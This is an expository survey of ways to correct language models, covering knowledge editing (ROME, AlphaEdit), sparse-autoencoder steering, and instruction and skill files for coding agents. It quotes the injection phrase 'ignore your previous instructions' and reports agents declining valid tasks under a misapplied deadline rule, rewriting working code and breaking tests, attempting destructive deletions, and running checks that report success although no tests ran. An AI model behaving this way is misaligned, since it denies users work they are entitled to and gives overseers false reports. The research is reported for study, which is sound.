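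In a second study, 104 people without professional experience played blackjack with advice from a similar model. Adjusting the model's concepts improved its advice only when the researchers deliberately gave people a model that misread some of the cards. In both studies, people apparently found it easier to see what was wrong with a concept than to get a better answer by changing it.

### Changing one fact in a language model

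A language model has no list of facts that a person could open and correct. Factual editing methods instead change some of its weights, the numbers that training has set. ROME, a method that Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, treats one layer of the network as a lookup table:

W × k = v

W is the layer's weights, k is the pattern of activity that represents a subject, such as a company, and v is the pattern that leads to the answer, such as the city where the company is based. To change the company's city from Lyon to Turin, ROME calculates a new v that makes the model answer "Turin". It then changes W just enough to produce that v from the same k, while disturbing other pairs of k and v as little as possible. The edit affects every later question about the company.

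If an edit moves a company from Lyon to a city in Italy, the model should also change the company's country to Italy and keep its founder the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests for such consequences, and found that prominent editing methods often failed to change the implied facts. In an expert system, the inference engine derived these consequences, which is why Davis's one new rule could correct three of MYCIN's errors. A language model may store "based in Lyon" and "a French company" separately, with no mechanism for updating one when the other changes.

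Editing one fact can also change others that have no logical connection to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations inside the model, which need not match the relations people see between facts. An editor therefore cannot tell from a fact's meaning which other facts to recheck.

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Akshat Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model edited one fact at a time slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability as the edits accumulated, then broke down abruptly.

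AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues presented in 2025, reduces this damage. It allows only changes to W that leave the output the same for a large sample of existing knowledge. If K contains the patterns for that sample and D is the change, the condition is D × K = 0, so that (W + D) × K = W × K. In tests with long series of edits, adding this step improved the scores of existing methods by 37% on average. The condition protects what the model already stores, which may include facts that the edit should have changed. It also does not ensure that the edit works through the meaning of the new sentence, a doubt that *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* raised.

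Researchers made the edits in these studies and took most of their facts from existing collections. A physician correcting a model's information about a drug would have the harder task of listing everything the correction implies.

### Steering with internal features

Researchers can also change a language model's behaviour without changing its weights. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity h into a sum of a few features out of many thousands:

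h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features at any moment. A researcher steers the model by adding more of one direction to h while the model produces text. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature of its Claude model that was active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge.

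A feature's label usually comes from the texts in which the feature is most active. But a feature that is active whenever a text mentions contracts does not necessarily make the model write about contracts. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature one score for how well it matches the input and another for its effect on the output. Features with high output scores were much more effective for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when their labels seemed to fit the purpose. This is a failure of fidelity, because the label correctly describes when the feature is active but misleads anyone who uses it to change behaviour. The remedy is to test a feature's effect before relying on its label.

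Steering a feature can also change behavior unrelated to its target. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, strengthened features connected with refusing harmful requests. The model became harder to trick into giving harmful answers but did worse on ordinary tests unrelated to refusal. In a study of social bias the same year, Anthropic found that steering a feature labelled as awareness of gender bias also changed the model's measured bias about age. In that study, moderate steering left general ability largely intact, while stronger steering reduced it. Researchers have since begun trying to predict such effects before changing a feature, as in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026).

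A written prompt is a strong baseline for steering, which means changing a model's behavior through its internal features. AxBench, a 2025 set of tests, measures how well different methods get a model to include a given concept in its answers. In the original results, sparse autoencoders did much worse than a prompt. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) shows that part of the gap came from poor labels. Steering worked substantially better when researchers chose features using texts already sorted by concept instead of labels written by a language model. It still worked less well than a prompt telling the model to include a concept, such as baseball, in everything it writes. Anyone who can describe the change they want can write such a prompt, whereas steering requires access to the network's internal activity and someone who can find and test the right feature.

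## Written instructions for language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 people have used prompts to correct language models on a large scale, beginning with system prompts, the instructions a company places before every conversation with its model. Three other kinds of text followed:

- Instruction files sit in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. A coding agent takes in the whole file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session.
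- Skill files each describe how to do one kind of task, such as analysing a particular laboratory measurement. The agent opens one only when a task seems to need it.
- Playbooks collect lessons from past failures, and a person or a model adds to them after each new one.

People who know a task are writing rules for it again, but in ordinary language and for a program that already does most of the work competently. Many of these people are programmers. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files, which were typically about 340 to 540 words long, depending on the agent. About 76% of a sample of the files covered testing, but only 15% mentioned security. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 25,532 rules from such files and found that almost two thirds were specific to one project, such as where to find a secret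 key.

Many of these rules began as corrections. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% had changed their rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition.

### How the text reaches the model

A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and its instructions are part of the text from which it calculates what comes next. Unlike an expert system, it has no inference engine to match rules with the case. The instructions make some actions more likely and others less likely. The model may miss an instruction, apply it in the wrong place or follow a conflicting one, without any error message.

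Where the text appears also matters. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain that Claude Code puts CLAUDE.md in a message directly after the system prompt, with a preamble instructing the model to follow it exactly. The project's code arrives later, as tool output, when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank system and user messages above tool output, so that a web page containing "ignore your previous instructions" cannot take over the agent. As a result, the model also ranks a line in the instruction file above the code it describes.

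Anyone who needs certainty has to use ordinary code outside the model. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used a script that checked every command before it ran. The script blocked 13 of 19 commands for deleting whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite a shared project history, but it also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

### Whether the files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested four agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 repositories. Each agent worked with no instruction file, with the developers' file, and with a model-written file. Success meant passing a set of tests. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average (p = 0.21) and the model-written files lowered it by 2% (p = 0.37), but neither effect was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The files also made the agents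 work longer, which increased costs by over 20% on average.

The agents paid attention to the instruction files. They used uv, a Python tool, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But descriptions of the repository's layout did not help them find the relevant code sooner, presumably because they could find it by searching.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from skill files. They tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks in fields from finance to natural science. Skills written or selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. With three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills and then solve the task using only those.

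| Agent and model | Success without skills | Change with curated skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The last column reflects more than how well models write. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, and writing them took effort away from the task. Others followed advice that was wrong but confidently stated. An earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) summarises, also found no benefit, but the loss was only 1.3 points, so the size of the loss evidently depends on the setup.

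Two differences probably explain why skills helped so much more than instruction files. First, Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their average reflects the benefit on tasks where skills matter, not the benefit of a typical skill. Second, a repository file often repeats what the agent can read in the code, while a skill can supply a procedure that the model does not know. Consistent with this, curated skills added 28.8 points in natural science but 11.6 in software engineering.

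Comprehensive skills, the longest kind, helped least, adding only 0.7 points compared with about 20 for compact and standard-length ones. However, Li and colleagues did not assign lengths to tasks at random. Curated skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill typically prescribed an elaborate procedure without specifying when a simpler one would be enough.

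Zhang and colleagues found that the content of the rules hardly mattered. They chose 58 programming tasks that Claude Code had solved once or twice in three attempts. It solved 50.0% of them without rules and 63.8% with rules, whether the rules were carefully chosen or randomly selected from other people's projects. They suggest that having rules makes the model work more carefully. However, in their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. The two runs without rules differ by about ten points, almost as much as the 13.8-point gain with rules, so chance could explain much of that gain.

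The evidence on cost also conflicts. A study of 124 code changes by Lulla and colleagues found that an AGENTS.md file reduced running time and output. That study reported medians for one agent, whereas *Evaluating AGENTS.md* averaged the total cost for each of four agents, so a few very long runs would affect only the averages. Newer models have since overtaken the models tested in all these studies, and a file that supplied knowledge the models lacked in 2025 may add nothing now.

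### How many instructions a model can follow

Tests of how well models follow many rules at once usually apply all the rules to a single answer, such as keywords it must include, and use a program to check each one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models with 10 to 500 rules. The strongest models did well up to a certain number of rules, then declined sharply. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models did distinctly worse with more than 15 constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that when five models were tested, almost no answer satisfied every rule once there were 80.

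The last result sounds worse than it is. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then:

probability of following all the rules = pⁿ

If mistakes were independent, a model that follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time would follow all of them in 45% of its answers, and one that follows each rule 95% of the time would do so in less than 2%. A model can therefore break a rule in almost every answer while following nearly all the rules. Mistakes are not fully independent, because instructions can interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that rewriting a set of instructions once, before use, reduced this interference for smaller models, while the best models did not need it.

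Tests with coding agents look more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent between 0 and 50 rules, and it solved between 59% and 67% of the tasks however many it had. But they measured whether the agent fixed the bug, which it can do while breaking several rules. Most rules in a repository are also irrelevant to any given task.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) measured compliance in 1,650 sessions and found no significant effect of the file's length, the order of its instructions or conflicts between them. The study varied the file's structure rather than the number of rules one answer had to satisfy, which may be why it found no decline in compliance. If so, people writing these files have more reason to worry about how many rules apply at once than about the total number.

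### Files that grow and go out of date

A typical change to a Claude Code instruction file adds 57 words, and across all three agents the typical deletion is under 15 words. Among 100 later changes that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues read, 66 added instructions and 19 removed them. *Catastrophic Remembering* (Chakrabarti, 2026) explains why people add more than they delete. Adding an instruction always takes little effort, but once people have forgotten the reason for it, they cannot easily tell whether deleting it is safe, because rules can depend on each other and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially.

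Clancey had made a similar point about missing justifications in MYCIN, but Chakrabarti could follow the problem in 1,867 repositories, where the average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Daniel Vaughan reports in a 2026 blog summary, also titled *Catastrophic Remembering*, that prompt comments eliminated 99.3% of the excess growth without lowering task satisfaction. These comments presumably keep the reason for an instruction next to it.

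Many other files never change. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files stayed as first written. The share was about 33% to 41% for the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied. They chose public projects that had some following and in which agents were already contributing code, so those files were probably in more active use.

Both kinds of file can contain errors. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) lists common mistakes, including too many rules and contradictory rules. For *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran a checker on 356 repositories, and in 23.0% of them it flagged instructions that referred to code that apparently no longer existed. Such a checker cannot detect a rule that uses current names but gives outdated advice. For example,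 after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated convention. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

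Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the existing code when it disagrees with the documentation. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped. This is strong evidence that the agents had followed the file because of its rank, not because they had missed the code. But in every project, the file was the outdated source. If a team had just written a new convention into the file, the same sentence would make agents keep using the old one.

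A wrong file path is different because the agent eventually finds that it does not work. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) compared leaving, correcting and deleting each of three outdated lines from real projects, in 732 runs on 22 tasks. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. They often shortened the command's output with a second command, which made the computer report success even though no tests had run. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own repair ran no tests.

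The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a developer who looked only at the results would not have noticed a problem. With the outdated test command, Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with the corrected line, an increase of a third. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra effort with the other two lines, one of which the agents never used because their tasks did not require it. No agent repaired the instruction file. Correcting the test command worked better than deleting it, because without it Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests.

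### Six weeks of upkeep in one repository

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 failures over about six weeks in a personal repository that three AI tools edited daily. Outdated documentation accounted for 48 of them, though two audits on a single day found 35 of those 48. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could recur, the policy was to add a written rule or an automatic check. The rule text grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. A manual clean-up cut it to 11,877, but three weeks later it had grown back to 15,122. XCON's maintainers changed about half their rules in a year, but the comparison is limited because the log is one person's notes and counts words and failures, not hours of work.

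Language models can help with the checking. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 compared the repository's documents with its files, a single run found on average about half of 47 known outdated statements, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. Nine runs with three models all missed the same 12 statements. The models were good at detecting contradictions between current files, but poor at finding errors that could be identified only from the project's history.

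Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also reran five old failures, three times with the fix and three times without. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not recur even without the fix. This suggests that some rules outlast the faults they were meant to correct, but only one of the three cases tested whether a written rule was still needed. In another, the agent never came close to running the dangerous command that the fix was designed to block.

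In the fourth task, the agent left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, and in neither of the two completed runs with the check. On an older model, a written rule about estimating running times made no difference. The samples are tiny, but the 30 sessions took ten minutes and would have cost about $3.55, so a team could repeat them whenever it changes models.

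### From repeated failures to one short rule

An expert who reviews an agent's work could spend hours on long records of failed attempts, most of which contain only a few decisions that mattered. Liu, Li and Klinkner (2026), in *SynAct*, propose a way to find those decisions. Their procedure works as follows:

1. The agent attempts each of up to 50 training tasks eight times.
2. A program finds points where several attempts reached the same situation but continued differently. It gives each point a score for how strongly the choice is connected with the way the attempt ended.
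3. The program keeps the highest-scoring point from each task and sends the best of these to the expert, together with what happened after each choice.
4. The expert groups the failures by cause and counts how many each cause explains. For the most common ones that a rule could repair, the expert writes a convention of two to four lines, plus a description of the mistake it prevents.
5. When the agent fails a new task, a model checks whether the failure matches that description. If it does, the agent tries once more with the convention in its prompt.
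6. The agent repeats the training tasks with the convention in place, and the expert revises it to deal with the remaining failures.

The score is the quantity ID3 used to choose an attribute. Here it measures how much knowing the agent's choice reduces uncertainty about the final result. Suppose a shop allows only one change per order, and a customer wants to change two items. In four of eight attempts, the agent submits the first change at once, and in the other four it first asks whether there is anything else. If the first four attempts all change one item and the other four all change both, the score is 1. If all eight end the same way, the score is 0, however different the choices look. If two of the four attempts that ask change both items and the other six attempts change only one, the score is 0.31. The calculation does not depend on which result is correct, so it also works when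 all eight attempts fail.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task with four small or medium-sized models. Success rose by an average of 8.3 points after one round and 11.7 points for the best of up to ten rounds, though picking the best round afterwards inflates the second figure. The aided agent also gets a second attempt, which the unaided agent does not, so part of either gain may come from trying again. Four other methods of learning from experience, using the same expert, gained one point or less on average.

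The "expert" in these tests was a language model, Claude Opus. Liu and colleagues think a person could do the same job, but they did not test this. Their evidence that it matters which decisions are chosen is mixed. In one comparison, choosing decisions by their score led to a gain of 12.5 points, and choosing at random led to a gain of 8.2. But with the final version of the procedure, the score, random choice and two other ways of choosing gave indistinguishable results after one round.

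The evidence for applying the convention selectively is better. When the researchers put it in every prompt, it turned 32 to 36 successes into failures on database tasks. The check in step 5 prevents this because the agent gets the convention only after its first attempt fails. A benchmark tests automatically whether that attempt succeeded, but in ordinary work a person may have to find out.

### Losing detail in a rewrite

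Having a model condense a growing file can badly hurt the model's performance. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang and colleagues describe a model that repeatedly rewrote its own notes while learning to use everyday apps. In one step, it shortened them from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved with no notes.

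Their system, ACE, instead keeps a playbook of separate items, each with an identifier and a record of how often it has helped or done harm. A model suggests changes to particular items, and ordinary code merges them into the playbook, so no step replaces the whole text. This protects rare but useful details. It also makes the playbook longer, and some of the advice may be irrelevant to the task. In Liu and colleagues' tests, ACE lowered one small model's success on database tasks by 3.6 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends small changes over large generated rewrites of instruction files. Small changes are also much easier for a person to review.

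### Many rules, or fewer rules with reasons

AI developers face a similar choice in the documents they use to shape a model's general behaviour. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally favours good judgement over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does contain. It argues that rules cannot anticipate every situation, and that training on a narrow rule may teach a broader lesson than intended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone talks about their feelings, even when this does not help them, might learn to put protecting itself first.

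The same document makes a good case for firm rules. They are predictable, violations are easy to see, and they do not depend on the model's judgement. It is also harder to persuade a model to break them. The constitution therefore includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

OpenAI's Model Spec reads more like a legal code. It ranks instructions by source, specifies which defaults a developer or user may change, and includes many examples of good and bad answers. But OpenAI also explains the purpose of many rules and asks models to consider what an instruction is meant to achieve. Both companies therefore use rules and reasons, but in different proportions.

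Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this question in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They trained models on feedback from another model, which judged answers against written principles. With a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", the largest models became harmless and expressed no desire for power. More detailed principles still gave better control over particular kinds of harm. A short principle can thus generalise well, but this one came without an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether reasons help. Researchers could test this by training two models on the same rules, giving reasons to only one, and comparing them on cases the rules do not cover.

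The best evidence for firm rules in instruction files concerns prohibitions. Zhang and colleagues removed 18 rules one at a time. The three whose removal clearly lowered success were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal raised it were all positive instructions such as "handle edge cases". Removing the rule against reorganising unrelated code lowered success by 20 points. Prohibitions may work well because they leave the method to an already competent agent. But the pattern disappears if only effects larger than ten points count, and one striking result among 18 comparisons could be due to chance.

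Another advantage of precise rules is that a program can enforce them, whereas nobody can write an automatic check for "use good judgement". Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a system called ContextCov, which turned written instructions into automatic checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

A precise rule can still apply where it serves no purpose. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's rules required agents to stop and ask before non-essential work when a deadline was close. During the replays, the agents worked on an old copy of the repository but took the current date from the computer, so its deadlines looked imminent. They declined 7 of the 30 tasks, although no real deadline was close. An agent that knew the rule was meant to protect its owner's time might have realised that the rule served no purpose here, or might have applied it anyway.

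Reasons also help whoever maintains the file, even if they make no difference to the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording each rule's owner, the reason for it and a condition for deleting it. If a rule addresses a fault in one model, the condition could be that the next model completes the same task without the rule.
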